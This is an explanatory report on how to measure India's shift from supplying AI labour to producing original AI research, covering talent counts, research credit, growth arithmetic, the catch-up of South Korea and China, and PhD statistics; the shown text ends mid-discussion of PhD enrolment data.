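# India's AI talent, research and startups, and how to measure its move from supplying labour to original research

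## What it means to move from supplying AI labour to producing AI research

India has one of the world's largest groups of workers with artificial intelligence (AI) skills, and its researchers publish many AI papers. But its companies do comparatively little basic AI research, and few of the leading AI models come from India. Officials, founders and critics there argue about whether the country mainly supplies people to work on AI systems that others design or has begun to produce research of its own. In January 2026, government economists asked in *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of the Finance Ministry's annual Economic Survey, whether India will remain "primarily a consumer of AI technologies" or become a real contributor to their development.

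What it means for India to move from supplying AI labour to producing AI research depends on how one defines research and credits it to a country. The same paper, patent or engineer can count as Indian in one sense and American in another.

### The industry behind the question

India's software-services industry builds, runs and maintains software for other companies, most of them foreign. *Technology Services Reimagination Ahead* (2026), a report from the government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, credits three decades of this work with driving exports and creating millions of jobs. *India Tech's Next Innings* (Gupta, Gandhi and Bahal, 2026), a Boston Consulting Group report, estimates that the whole technology sector contributes nearly 7% of GDP. The trade association Nasscom expected the sector to employ 5.95 million people in the fiscal year that ended in March 2026, according to Deccan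 Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026*.

The industry's sources of income explain much of the worry. Nasscom's *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) estimates that year's revenue at $315 billion, including $246 billion (78%) from exports. Services for clients' computer systems brought in $149 billion. Software products, which a company designs once and sells many times, brought in $23 billion, about 7% of the total. Another $63 billion came from engineering and research-and-development services, where Indian teams help develop other companies' products. Some of that work may count as research rather than labour, but the revenue figure alone does not show how much.

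Engineering colleges supply workers to this industry. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found, using data up to about 2019, that India produced almost twice as many master's-level engineering graduates as the United States but fewer than a third as many PhDs.

Critics read such numbers as a sign that the system trains people to carry out other people's designs. Sri Raman wrote in *India's AI Deficit* (2026) that India's engineering pipeline "Produces Workers, Not Innovators". Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of the Indian AI company Sarvam, compared India's position to the colonial era, when it exported raw cotton and imported finished cloth. He said India now exports data and imports intelligence, Business Today's *India's ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success* (2026) reported.

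Officials have made similar complaints. In April 2025 the commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, compared Indian startups with Chinese ones working on robotics and electric vehicles, and asked whether Indians would be happy "being delivery boys and girls", according to Outlook Business' *Startups vs Piyush Goyal*. Founders objected. One called on the government and large holders of Indian capital to support the teams trying to build local champions instead of pulling them down, according to Rediff's *Goyal's Comment Sparks Startup Uproar* (2025). In December 2026 S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, urged companies to develop robotics products within India "rather than merely contributing to innovations led elsewhere", as quoted in IANS's *India must move early on physical AI, robotics to build deep-tech edge* (2026).

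AI has also made supplying labour a riskier business. The Finance Ministry's economists warned that foreign firms which relied on Indian staff for most of their work may no longer need to, and that this could weaken the industry's main selling point. Investors had the same fear in February 2026, when a sell-off cut the market value of Indian IT companies by about $44 billion. Nasscom is more hopeful, though it represents these companies. It described an industry moving from carrying out orders to helping clients define what they want.

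### AI labour and original AI research

AI labour is work that applies, adapts, tests or maintains AI systems to someone else's design. Original AI research produces new methods, findings or models that others use or build on.

The terms "supplying AI labour" and "producing AI research" do not describe how clever a person is or how hard the work is. Keeping a fraud-detection system running for a bank with millions of customers may take more skill than writing a paper, and one engineer may do both in the same week. The definition of research also includes two tests, whether a method is new and whether others use it. A specialist can judge the first on the day the method appears, but the second becomes clear only after some years, so any measure of original research lags behind the work.

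An engineer in Bengaluru who adapts an American company's language model to sort insurance claims for a European client is supplying AI labour, because other people designed the model and the client set the task. The work adds to India's exports and its number of AI workers but produces no paper or patent. If the engineer then finds a cheaper way to adapt models to languages with little written text, publishes it, and sees other teams adopt it, that finding is original research. The engineer's employer, job title and salary have not changed, so a count based on job titles would miss it.

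The example also shows why labour and research are connected. The Finance Ministry's economists wrote that the skill of building and scaling models is "underground knowledge", which people seldom write down and can learn only through hands-on experience. An engineer who adapts models may pick up some of it. How much depends on how closely the job involves working on the model itself, since changing a setting in a finished product teaches little about training a model.

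An Indian citizen who publishes an AI method from Stanford University is doing research, but it is hard to decide which country to credit. Most databases assign a paper to a country by the author's address, which here is in the United States. Another approach is to count by origin. *Knowledge, Knowledge… Knowledge for My Economy* (Freeman, 2015), a Harvard economist's study of South Korea's rise in science, used a program that guesses authors' ethnic origin from their surnames to find Korean researchers wherever they worked. This method includes emigrants, but it cannot distinguish a citizen who left last year from the American grandchild of emigrants.

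The hardest case is an Indian team that invents a method in Bengaluru for an American owner. Many such teams work in global capability centres, which are offices in India where foreign companies do technical or business work for the whole company. Citing the Economic Survey, telecomlive reported that India had more than 1,700 of these centres in fiscal 2024, with over 1.9 million staff. The staff figure includes all employees, with no separate count of researchers. When one of these teams invents something, the inventors live in India but the parent company owns the patent.

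| Case | Kind of work | Credit by place of work | Credit by nationality | Credit by owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer in Bengaluru adapts a foreign model for a client | AI labour | India | India | Usually the client or the model's developer |
| Indian citizen publishes a method from Stanford | Original research, if others use it | United States | India | United States, if the work leads to a patent |
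| Indian team invents a method for a US company | Original research, if others use it | India | India | United States |

The right measure depends on the question. Where researchers work shows whether India has working laboratories. Their nationality gives some indication of how well Indian schools and universities prepare people. Ownership determines who earns the income from an invention and who decides what to do with it next. People who disagree about whether India "does" AI research are often using different measures.

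### Choices behind every count

Apart from the question of credit, anyone who counts AI activity makes several further choices, and each can change how India looks.

A stock is a quantity on a given date, such as the number of people with AI skills who live in India. A flow is a quantity over a period, such as the number of PhDs that universities award in a year. Suppose a country has 100,000 AI workers, and in one year 12,000 graduates join them, 1,000 people arrive from abroad, 8,000 emigrate and 2,000 retire or change field. The stock rises 3% to 103,000, while net migration is minus 7,000, or minus 700 for every 10,000 workers. A minister could truthfully say that the talent pool is growing even as an opponent truthfully says that the country is losing talent. If the people who leave are the best trained, the country loses research ability even though its stock of AI workers is growing.

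**Total or per head.** India has a large total of almost everything and a small amount per person. Freeman argued that a country's contribution to world knowledge depends on its absolute resources, so that a populous country such as China or India could lead while spending a smaller share of its GDP on research than a country of Korea's size. He tested the role of size with data on 37 countries from 1981 to 2011, in a regression of this form:

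log(papers) = a + b × log(GDP per head) + c × log(population)

GDP is GDP per head multiplied by population, so if b and c are about equal, the two terms merge into one and the number of papers depends on total GDP, whether it comes from many people or from rich ones. Freeman found b and c close to equal in the comparison across countries. The share of GDP that a country spent on research and development also had a large effect of its own, although he cautioned that the regression could not show that raising the share causes more papers. India was not among the 37 countries, but the result suggests that it is fairer to compare India with economies of similar size than with countries of similar population.

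A count of papers gives the same weight to a method that thousands of teams adopt and to a paper nobody reads. According to Freeman, between 20% and 30% of scientific papers have no citations. Counting citations corrects for this, but it favours countries with many researchers, because researchers tend to cite their compatriots. Citations to the most highly cited papers come from a wider range of scientists, outside the authors' own circles, so they are better evidence that others build on the work.

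Suppose a paper has one author in Bengaluru, one at Stanford and one in London. Full counting credits India, the United States and Britain with one paper each, so the paper is counted three times. Fractional counting credits each country with a third of a paper. The figures Freeman used for patent families (all the filings in different countries that protect one invention) use fractional counting, dividing each family according to where its named inventors live.

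The choice between full and fractional counting affects measured growth as well as level. If Indian authors take part in 100 papers in one year, all written by all-Indian teams, both counts are 100. If some years later they take part in 150, of which 50 come from all-Indian teams and 100 have half their authors abroad, the full count has risen by 50%, but the fractional count is still 100. CSET found that Indian AI researchers were less likely to work with foreign co-authors than researchers in the other nine of the ten largest producers of AI papers. Full counting therefore inflates those countries' output more than India's.

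### From talent pool to research base

A large talent pool becomes a research base only if enough of its members get research training, stay in the country or return to it, have money and computing power, and produce original work, and if India keeps the results. CSET's analysts stated the common assumption that the stronger the supply of talent, the better the research, patents and investment. This is plausible, but it leaves out those conditions.

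In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who can do AI work, each condition holds for only some of those who met the conditions before it.

| Condition | Invented rate | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Can do AI work | – | 1,000 |
| Has research training | 5% | 50 |
| Stays or returns | 40% | 20 |
| Has money and computing power | 50% | 10 |
| Produces original work | 20% | 2 |
| An Indian institution or company owns the result | 50% | 1 |

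A country with a pool of only 200 people, of whom 25% have research training, reaches the same final figure if its other rates match, so pool size is weak evidence about research when the rates are unknown. Simply multiplying the rates ignores how they influence one another. People emigrate because laboratories at home lack equipment, and a well-equipped laboratory draws some of them back, so improving one rate may also improve another.

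Indian observers agree most on the need for research training. Suri (2025), in *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle*, written for the think tank Carnegie India, sorted AI talent into a top tier who do advanced research, a middle tier who develop applications, and a low tier who manage and implement projects. He concluded that most of India's AI talent is in the low tier. Employers also complain to him and others that many engineering graduates are not ready for work. When the think tank The Dialogue surveyed 308 people with a stake in Indian AI, they named a shortage of skilled talent among the main constraints, according to Rediff's *Report Highlights Key Challenges For India's AI Growth* (2026). India can have both this shortage and enormous talent counts if the two refer to different skills, as Suri's tiers imply. A PhD is not the only route into research, since some people learn it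 on the job, but this applies much more to engineers who train models than to those who install them.

The evidence on emigration is mixed. Suri reported that nearly all of India's top AI researchers pursued careers abroad in 2019 and that almost 20% stayed in 2022. Those who leave may still contribute to Indian research by returning with skills they could not have acquired at home or by writing papers with former colleagues. The Finance Ministry's economists therefore proposed bringing back people who have worked on large models and having them train others.

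The same economists advised India against centring its strategy on large models, because they judged that it has limited access to advanced computing and little money for training them. They preferred small models for particular uses, which run on cheap hardware. If they are right, India needs less computing power than it would to compete with the largest laboratories. But a country could use small models throughout its hospitals and farms and still take every underlying method from abroad. Small models count as original research when their makers find something that other developers adopt.

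In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, a November 2026 opinion article, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan objected to judging progress by the number of companies the government supports or the computing power it hands out. Both are inputs, and original output is a separate condition because researchers with training and equipment can still spend their time on minor variations of known methods.

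The most disputed part of the argument is whether India must also keep the results. The Finance Ministry's economists wanted the value of Indian data and intellectual property to stay in the country, and Krishnan and Raghavan made the same point. The counterargument is that an American company's laboratory in Bengaluru trains Indian researchers, some of whom later start companies or teach, so India has a research base if the work happens there, whoever owns it. The reply is that a foreign owner can close the laboratory, move the project or keep the method secret, and that the profits finance the next round of research elsewhere. Foreign-owned research in India is therefore stronger evidence of ability than of a research base that would last without its owners.

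### Growth, doubling time and world share

India's figures start from different levels and cover different years, so comparing them requires a common measure of pace. If a count goes from X0 to X1 over n years, its average annual growth rate is

g = (X1/X0)^(1/n) − 1

Nasscom's estimate of industry revenue rose from $297 billion to $315 billion in one year, so the growth rate g is 6.1%. Freeman reported that South Korea's yearly number of triadic patent families (inventions for which the owner seeks protection in the United States, Europe and Japan) grew nearly fourfold between 1999 and 2010. Over 11 years, that is just under 13.4% a year, because 4^(1/11) is about 1.134.

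The doubling time is the number of years a count needs to double at a steady rate:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

At 6.1% annual growth, a quantity doubles in about 12 years, and at 13.4% in about five and a half. Dividing 70 by the percentage rate gives a quick approximation.

These formulas use only the first and last years, so an unusual year at either end distorts the result. They also mislead when counts are small. A country that goes from one leading model to two has grown by 100%, although it has released only one more model. For small counts, the raw numbers are less misleading than a growth rate. Changes in definition also distort growth rates. If a statistician adds a new category of AI skill halfway through the period, part of the measured growth comes from the new category.

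A country gains ground only if its count grows faster than the world's. World share is India's count divided by the world's count for the same indicator and year. If India grows at gI and the world at gW, the share changes each year by

(1 + gI)/(1 + gW) − 1

which is positive only when gI is larger than gW.

In a hypothetical case, India publishes 5,000 of the world's 50,000 AI papers in one year, or 10%. Five years later, it publishes 10,000 of 125,000. India can accurately report that its output has doubled, growing 14.9% a year, but the world's output has grown 20.1% a year, so India's share has fallen to 8%.

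India's share of the world's papers rises slowly even when its count grows clearly faster than the world's. If India's count grows by 20% a year and the world's by 15%, India's share grows by about 4.3% a year (from 10% to 10.43%, for example) and takes about 16 years to double. India's share can also fall while research at home grows. The 5,000 extra papers in the example still add to India's research, and the people who wrote them have gained research experience. Growth in the count reflects India's own capacity, while growth in the share reflects its position relative to other countries.

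### How South Korea and China caught up

Economists call it "catch-up" when a poorer country narrows the gap in technology and income with the leaders. The case they have studied most is South Korea, which was among the world's poorest countries in the 1950s. The government founded a national research institute in 1966, a science ministry in 1967 and an advanced institute of science and technology in 1971, yet research remained negligible until the 1980s. *Innovation–Development Detour in South Korea* (Lee, 2024) attributes the country's later success, despite poor starting conditions, to government initiative, including industrial policy.

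In Korea, research spending and university training grew first, followed by the number of papers and then their influence. Korea spent 0.3% to 0.4% of GDP on research and development in the 1960s and 1970s, about a third of the average among rich countries. By 2012, Freeman reported, the figure was 4.36%, nearly twice the rich-country average. University enrolment rose sharply over the same decades. In 1981 Korea published far fewer papers than expected for its income and population, and it reached the expected number only around 2009. International patent filings stayed near the expected level until the 2000s and then rose above it. Korean papers from the three decades to 2007 received on average about half as many citations as American ones.

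Patent citations give an earlier signal. Patent applicants cite the earlier patents their inventions draw on, and economists use these citations to trace where knowledge came from. Lee and Lee (2018), in *The National Innovation System (NIS) and Readiness for the 4th Industrial Revolution*, measured how often a country's inventors cite patents from their own country. They used American patents for every country because patent offices apply different standards. Drawing on a 2013 book by Keun Lee, they reported that Korea's rate was low in the early 1980s, rose quickly from the middle of that decade and reached the average of the advanced countries by the late 1990s. Korean inventors had begun to build on Korean inventions well before Korean papers matched American ones in influence.

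This measure comes close to the definition of original research because it records use by others. However, a low rate can be a sign of either dependence or openness. Among the five countries that Lee and Lee compared in the 2010s, Britain had the lowest rate of domestic citation and the highest score for originality, which they measured by the range of fields a patent draws on. The change in a country's rate over time is therefore more informative than its level.

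Lee and Lee also explained how latecomers can enter a field. In the mid-1980s, Korea and Taiwan moved from textiles to electronics and semiconductors, where inventions draw mostly on recent patents. Old knowledge loses its value quickly in such fields, so a newcomer has less to learn. AI seems to fit this pattern, since its methods also go out of date within a few years. But the theory concerns barriers of knowledge, and building the largest AI models now also requires a great deal of money and computing power. Korea's route is therefore a better guide for Indian work on smaller models than on the largest ones.

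In the 2010s Korea's patents still scored low on originality, and a few large companies held many of them. A country can close most of the gap in income and patent numbers by improving quickly on other people's technologies, so those figures are not enough to establish that its research is original.

Kim and Lee (2015) compared countries over time and found that companies mattered more than universities for turning knowledge into economic growth. *Different Impacts of Scientific and Technological Knowledge on Economic Growth* reports that patents were associated with growth but academic papers were not, and that producing papers did not automatically lead to patents. Corporate research spending was the main source of patents, and Latin American countries had less of it than East Asian ones. These findings are directly relevant to India, which has many AI papers, few patents and little private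 basic research. Among individual companies, *Patterns of Catch-up in Technologies and Markets*, by researchers at Seoul National University, found that latecomers tend to catch up in technology before sales, so a startup's revenue is a poor early test of its research.

China's experience complicates the condition that people must stay. Of the Koreans who earned American doctorates in science and engineering in 2006, 42% were still working in the United States in 2011. For Chinese and Indian graduates, Freeman put the rate at 80% to 90%. China still became, with the United States, the dominant source of AI patents. Part of the reason is that far fewer students earned doctorates in the United States than at home. Around 2012, the American number was only 9% to 14% of the domestic number for Koreans, Chinese and Indians, so a country with a large doctoral system could lose most of its American-trained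 graduates and still add researchers every year. China also tripled its spending on basic research between 1998 and 2012, and its inventors increasingly cited Chinese patents, as Korean inventors had earlier come to cite Korean ones. Beijing also paid to bring young scientists back through the Young Thousand Talents programme. The Finance Ministry's economists in Delhi credit the programme with a significant rise in China's research productivity.

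## Who counts as AI talent in India

Estimates of how many people in India can do AI work range from about 5,000 to more than 600,000, mostly because definitions differ. A wide definition includes an accountant who lists an AI tool among her skills, while a narrow one includes only engineers who build AI systems, the group that research depends on.

### Skills that people list on LinkedIn

The widest measure in common use is based on the skills that LinkedIn members list on their own profiles. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* uses it to compare countries by "relative AI skill penetration rate". India ranks first at 2.95, which means that AI skills appear in Indian profiles almost three times as often as the global average. The rate is 2.02 in the United States and 1.83 in Germany.

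The score is a ratio and can't be converted into a number of people. LinkedIn compares members across the same set of occupations, according to Governance Now's *AI@Work* (2026). Suppose AI skills make up 6% of the skills that software engineers list in one country, against 2% for software engineers worldwide. The country scores 3.0 for that occupation whether it has 500 software engineers or five million. India's score, like a world share, can fall while the number of Indians with AI skills rises.

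LinkedIn's measure of talent concentration, the share of a country's members whom it classes as AI talent, is closer to a headcount. India's share was 1.01% in 2025, level with Canada and behind eleven countries, including Israel (2.10%) and Singapore (1.82%). India can lead on penetration but rank twelfth on concentration partly because penetration compares people in the same occupations, while concentration covers all members.

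Nobody tests the skills that LinkedIn members claim, and "AI skill" is a broad label. LinkedIn separates engineering skills, used to build and deploy AI systems, from literacy skills, which show familiarity with AI tools. Literacy skills have grown faster in both India and the United States. Among Americans, the fastest-growing literacy skill in 2025 was AI prompting, and the fastest-growing engineering skills included "AI productivity" and "AI strategy", which a manager could list without having trained a model.

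### India's 16% share of the world's AI talent

Officials often cite India's share of the world's AI talent. UNESCO and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology put it at about 16% in a February 2026 report on India's readiness for AI, according to *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment* (2026) from CADE, a digital-policy project. The assessment took eighteen months and drew on consultations with more than 600 people from government, universities, industry and civil society, but such consultations cannot count a workforce. It also relied on secondary research, according to Outlook Business' *Tier II and III cities lag in AI awareness*, so the 16% probably came from an earlier publication.

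The same number appeared that month in KPMG's *Artificial intelligence for Bharat* (2026), beside a claim that India's AI workforce had more than tripled since 2016. *AI for ALL* (2026), a white paper by Boston Consulting Group and the technology company Prosus, also gave the number, describing roughly 16% of the world's AI talent as "residing" in India. Free Press Journal's *India Holds 16 Per Cent Of World's AI Talent* (2026), a news-agency story about the white paper, changed this to 16% "of Indian origin". Many Indian researchers live abroad, so 16% is unlikely to be right for both descriptions.

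India has about 17% of the world's population, so a 16% share of the world's AI talent would mean that people in India are about as likely to count as AI talent as people elsewhere. That may be true of basic AI skills, but counts of people who publish AI work give a very different result.

### Jobs that employers want to fill

The figures that newspapers quote most for India's AI headcount come from *Advancing India's AI Skills*, a 2024 paper by the consultancy Deloitte and the trade association Nasscom. They expected employers' demand for AI talent to grow 15% a year, from between 600,000 and 650,000 people in 2022 to more than 1.25 million in 2027. The business magazine Entrepreneur then presented these demand figures as India's "AI talent pool".

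In August 2022 Nasscom estimated that 416,000 people worked in the field and that employers wanted about 629,000. Treating the second figure as the number of workers overstates the total by about half, because more than 200,000 of those jobs were unfilled. Nasscom attributed the demand partly to the growth of big data, which suggests that its category extends well beyond people who build AI models.

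Deloitte and Nasscom sort AI skills into five groups. The "AI informed" know the subject in general terms, and "AI users" apply AI in fields such as finance or marketing. "AI integrators" fit AI tools into existing computer systems, while "AI builders" develop software and applications. "AI experts" do new research and can develop models from scratch. Most of this work is AI labour, however skilled. Original research would come mainly from the experts, with some from the builders.

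Companies' training totals give a similar figure. Nasscom estimated that leading technology companies had 650,000 to 700,000 people "trained on AI", according to Editorji's *India has less than 2,000 senior AI engineers to build core products*. Tata Consultancy Services trained 350,000 employees in 2023–24, and Wipro trained 220,000. Together, the two companies trained more people in a year than Nasscom had found in the whole field in 2022. Jagdish Mitra, a board member of the National Skill Development Corporation, called this training "more mass market" and argued that training for particular processes and industries would be more valuable.

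### People with published AI work

The talent-analytics firm Zeki counts people who have produced AI research, a data repository or a new model, in a group of countries that excludes China. In 2025 it identified 50,460 AI authors and inventors in India, according to Stanford HAI, against 220,520 in the United States and 48,520 in Germany. India ranked second, but its lead over Germany was only 4%. China, which leads the world in AI papers and patent grants, would almost certainly rank above India if Zeki included it.

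With a population of 1.4 billion, India has about 3.6 such people per 100,000 inhabitants. The United States has 64.8, Singapore 109.5 and Switzerland 110.5, so the American rate is 18 times India's and the Swiss rate about 31 times. If Freeman is right about the importance of absolute resources, the total matters more for how much a country can contribute to world research. The rate per head shows how few of India's people have published AI work.

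Zeki's data also allow a rough check of the 16% figure. The 21 countries in Stanford HAI's chart together have about 523,000 AI authors and inventors, and India has 9.6% of them. Adding China would lower India's share further. The 16% figure must therefore be based on a wider definition of talent, or on no consistent definition.

Of the methods in this section, Zeki's is the closest to a count of researchers. But a paper or dataset can exist without anyone else using it, and the definition of original research requires that use. A smaller share of the Indian authors hold doctorates than in most of the other countries, and more AI talent left India than arrived in 2025, as ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026) reported. Zeki's coverage may also vary by country. South Korea has the most granted AI patents per head of any country, yet Zeki found 5,960 people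 there, fewer than half as many as in the Netherlands. If Zeki finds work in English more easily than in Korean, its ranking favours India.

### Engineers who build core systems

The smallest estimates come from Xpheno, an Indian staffing firm. It estimated that 18,000 to 20,000 professionals had some exposure to AI, of whom 4,000 to 5,000 were "true AI specialists" (Panda, 2026, *India's AI talent gap*). The others had mostly trained to apply AI tools rather than to build models or infrastructure. Kamal Karanth, Xpheno's co-founder, divided AI skills into service work and core engineering, and judged that India was short of core engineering skills.

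The figure of 20,000 people with "some exposure" to AI cannot be literally true, since individual companies have trained many times that number. Xpheno described the group more clearly in 2024, as people with the minimum skills, experience and exposure to core AI whom employers could reach. That pool is less than half the size of Zeki's count, probably because a recruiter looks for people companies can hire, whereas Zeki also includes professors and students who have published. The counts overlap, but a narrower one is not simply a subset of a wider one.

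Xpheno's "core" AI products include AI-based apps, tools and platforms, and an engineer can build a good app entirely from other people's methods, without doing research. The number of people in India who develop new AI methods could be smaller than 5,000 if we count only these engineers, or larger if we add university researchers.

Each way of counting makes its own errors:

| Method | People it can wrongly include | People it can miss |
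|---|---|---|
| Skills that people list themselves | Members who list a skill they rarely use | People without a profile, and researchers who do not list AI skills |
| Employers' estimates of their staffing needs | Workers who do not exist, because the jobs are vacant | University researchers and students |
| Published work | Authors of papers or datasets that nobody uses | Engineers whose employers keep their work private |
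| Job titles and career histories | People with "AI" in their title who only install finished tools | Researchers outside the job market, and engineers whose title does not mention AI |

### How fast the numbers are growing

Figures for AI hiring look the most dramatic and are easy to misunderstand. *Global assessments reflect India's growing strength in AI talent and infrastructure* (2025), a government release from the Press Information Bureau, credited India with "an annual hiring rate of about 33%", the highest in the world. The underlying LinkedIn figure, 33.4% for 2024, was the growth in the ratio of AI hiring to all hiring, as *The AI Engine* (2025), an article in the IIT Madras magazine Shaastra, explained. It is not the share of workers hired in a year. If AI hiring rises by 40% in a year when all hiring rises by 5%, the relative growth is 1.40/1.05 − 1, or about 33%.

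According to Stanford HAI, the figure fell to 4.43% for 2025, and India dropped out of the top fifteen countries, which Indonesia led with 31.7%. AI hiring in India still grew faster than overall hiring. The fall does not show that companies hired fewer AI workers, because a relative rate can shrink when overall hiring rises. LinkedIn's *Building a Future of Work That Works* (2026) put overall hiring in India 40% above its pre-pandemic level.

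LinkedIn's April 2026 update showed that AI engineering hiring in India had risen 59.5% in a year, the fastest growth of any country in the comparison, according to LatestLY's *Hiring Surge in India* (2026). This was not an acceleration from 4.43%, because the new series covered only engineering jobs and measured their growth directly instead of relative to other hiring. Madhyamam's *India leads global AI hiring growth at 59.5%, says LinkedIn report* (2026) described the same 59.5% as growth in job postings. The difference matters because a company can advertise a job for months without hiring anyone. In 2025 the staffing firm Quess estimated that Indian workers filled only one in ten vacancies for generative-AI engineers, Shaastra reported.

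The number of people in the field grows more slowly than hiring in a boom year:

| Series | Earlier figure | Later figure | Growth a year | Same definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of LinkedIn members classed as AI talent | About 0.46% (2019) | 1.01% (2025) | 14% | Yes, although what counts as an AI skill changes |
| Employers' demand for AI talent | 600,000–650,000 (2022) | Over 1.25 million (2027, forecast) | 15% | Yes, but the later figure is a forecast |
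| Xpheno's pool | Just under 21,000 (2024) | 18,000–20,000 (2026) | Slightly negative | Probably, although the wording changed |
| Xpheno's core group | Under 2,000 senior engineers (2024) | 4,000–5,000 specialists (2026) | Over 40%, if comparable | No |

KPMG's claim that the workforce has more than tripled since 2016 implies growth of at least 11% or 12% a year. That is close to the 14% and 15% in the table, and at such rates a workforce doubles every five to six years. The agreement is only moderately reassuring, because a share of LinkedIn members is not a headcount and KPMG may have drawn on similar data. LinkedIn's growth figures also include people who add a skill to their profile because employers have begun to ask for it.

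Xpheno's figures are not good evidence that the number of core engineers has more than doubled. In 2024 the firm counted senior engineers who could build core AI products, and in 2026 it counted specialists without mentioning seniority. Some juniors will have gained experience in between. But if the core group had grown by 2,000 or 3,000 people, the pool around it would probably have grown too, and it did not. Most of the increase probably comes from the wider definition.

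### What the unmet demand is for

NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (October 2025), an official report, cites Nasscom's estimate that India's supply of AI talent meets 50% of demand. It projects that demand will grow by 25% a year and supply by 15%. Demand would rise from between 800,000 and 850,000 people in 2024 to more than 1.25 million in 2026, when supply would cover about 42% of it at those growth rates.

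The official starting figure of 50% is hard to reconcile with Nasscom's earlier numbers. In 2022 Nasscom reported a gap of 51%, which it calculated by dividing the 213,000 missing workers by the 416,000 existing ones. Measured against demand, the shortfall was 34%, so supply met about two-thirds of demand. If supply had then grown by 15% a year, it would have reached about 550,000 in 2024, still two-thirds of demand. Misreading the 51% gap as a share of demand would explain the official figure, although the newer estimate may use different data. The staffing firm TeamLease Digital's forecast of a 53% gap by 2026, the headline of Entrepreneur India's *India's AI Market Grows but Talent Gap Expected to Reach 53%*, is ambiguous in the same way. Supply would meet 47% of demand if the gap is measured against demand, but 65% if it is measured against supply.

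A shortage of AI workers matters for research only if employers want researchers. NITI Aayog divides the new jobs into three kinds. Enterprise roles include prompt engineers, AI architects and specialists who check AI systems for bias. Frontier roles combine AI with another new technology, such as quantum computing. "AI for AI" covers the research scientists and engineers who create the next models. The forecast of 1.25 million combines all three kinds, but enterprise roles are the most common, according to the roadmap.

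Other evidence suggests that most of the demand is for AI labour. LatestLY reported that manufacturers and smaller businesses led the adoption of skills for putting AI to use. Xpheno found companies hiring for software and data engineering, analytics, solutions architecture and machine learning. Global capability centres are another large source of demand. NITI Aayog estimates that about 70% of the new ones list AI among their three main talent needs, and some of their teams build AI systems for the parent company. If Indian workers filled all 1.25 million jobs, the number of AI workers would roughly triple from its 2024 level, but the number of researchers might rise much less.

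India also has a smaller shortage of people for work closer to research. In 2024 Sangeeta Gupta, a senior vice-president at Nasscom, applied the 51% gap to the niche skills needed to build core AI, whereas Nasscom's 2022 figure had covered the whole field. Her use of the figure is consistent with Quess's finding about generative-AI vacancies. Short company courses are unlikely to fill such jobs, because they mostly teach staff to use finished tools. Panda reported that the government plans to push universities from application-level coding towards model-level engineering, and that it expects more than 500 institutions to update their curricula.

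## Doctoral training and the supply of researchers

Few of India's unfilled AI jobs require a researcher, but India needs researchers if it wants to develop its own AI methods. Most countries train them through the PhD, in which a student spends several years on an unsolved problem under a supervisor and must write a thesis that examiners accept as original.

The novelty requirement makes the PhD a convenient benchmark, because novelty is also one of the two tests of original research. Governments also count PhDs regularly, whereas nobody counts the engineers who learn research on the job. But examiners judge a thesis before other people have had time to build on it, so the degree is evidence that someone can do research but little evidence that the research proved useful. A count of PhDs also gives equal weight to a doctorate from the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru and one from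 a university that opened a few years ago.

### Students, degrees and fields

People who quote India's PhD numbers may mean any of several counts, and the largest is about 700 times the smallest.

| Count | Number | Period | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD students, all fields | About 344,000 | 2023–24 | Includes people who will never finish |
| PhDs awarded, all fields | 32,588 | 2021–22 | Covers every subject, not only technical ones |
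| PhDs awarded in engineering and technology | 6,270 | 2021–22 | Includes civil and mechanical engineering, and omits AI theses in other departments |
| PhDs awarded in AI | Fewer than 500 | Quoted in 2025 | Has no published definition |

All the figures except the one for AI come from the government's yearly All India Survey on Higher Education. According to the Ministry of Education's *AISHE 2021-22*, science had the most new PhDs that year, with 7,408, followed by engineering and technology. Together they made up 42% of the total.

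Neither field corresponds to computing. The ministry counts computer engineering under engineering and technology. AI is even harder to isolate, because a student can write a thesis on machine translation in a linguistics department, or on using AI to read X-rays in an electrical engineering department.

PhD enrolment can rise without any increase in graduates, because it also rises when students take longer to finish. If the average PhD went from five years to six with the same yearly intake, enrolment would rise 20% with no extra graduates. In 2021–22 India had about 213,000 PhD students and awarded one degree for every 6.5 of them. If enrolment were steady and everyone finished, this would mean that the average PhD took six and a half years, but some students drop out, and a growing intake puts more people in the early years.

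Two counts of India's PhD students from 2015 may differ because one covers new admissions and the other total enrolment. The University Grants Commission, India's university regulator, counted 27,001 PhD enrolments in March 2015, according to Business Standard's *27,001 students enrolled for PhD as on March 31, 2015*, while the ministry's survey found about 117,000 PhD students in 2014–15. If the regulator counted only the students who joined that year, the two figures imply an average stay of a little over four years. The regulator may also have covered fewer institutions.

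### The jump in PhD enrolment

In July 2026 the ministry released the surveys for 2022–23 and 2023–24 together. The number of PhD students had reached about 344,000, as Pavithra (2026), in *AISHE 2023–24*, reported. That was 61% more than two years earlier, while total enrolment in higher education had grown by about 4%. Growth had been slower before:

| Period | PhD students at start | PhD students at end | Growth a year |
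|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 to 2019–20 | 117,000 | 203,000 | 11.7% |
| 2019–20 to 2021–22 | 203,000 | 213,000 | 2.4% |
| 2021–22 to 2023–24 | 213,000 | 344,000 | 27% |
| Whole period | 117,000 | 344,000 | 12.7% |

Such a sudden rise could come from a change in what the survey covers, because the ministry relies on what institutions upload. Each institution appoints an officer to fill in the form, and no investigator visits, according to the Ministry of Education's *All India Survey on Higher Education Instruction Manual* (2020). The officer can start from a form pre-filled with the previous year's answers.

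Response rates account for little of the rise. In 2021–22, 1,162 of the 1,168 registered universities took part, and in 2023–24, 1,278 of 1,289 did, according to NDTV's *STEM Enrolment Crosses 1 Crore Mark, Women's Share Rises To 44%* (2026). If the 116 additional universities had as many PhD students as the average university, they would account for about 21,000 of the 131,000 extra students, and new universities probably have fewer. Wider coverage would also have raised the numbers at other levels, but undergraduate enrolment fell by 93,000 between 2022–23 and 2023–24 while the number of participating institutions rose by about 3,350, The Wire reported.

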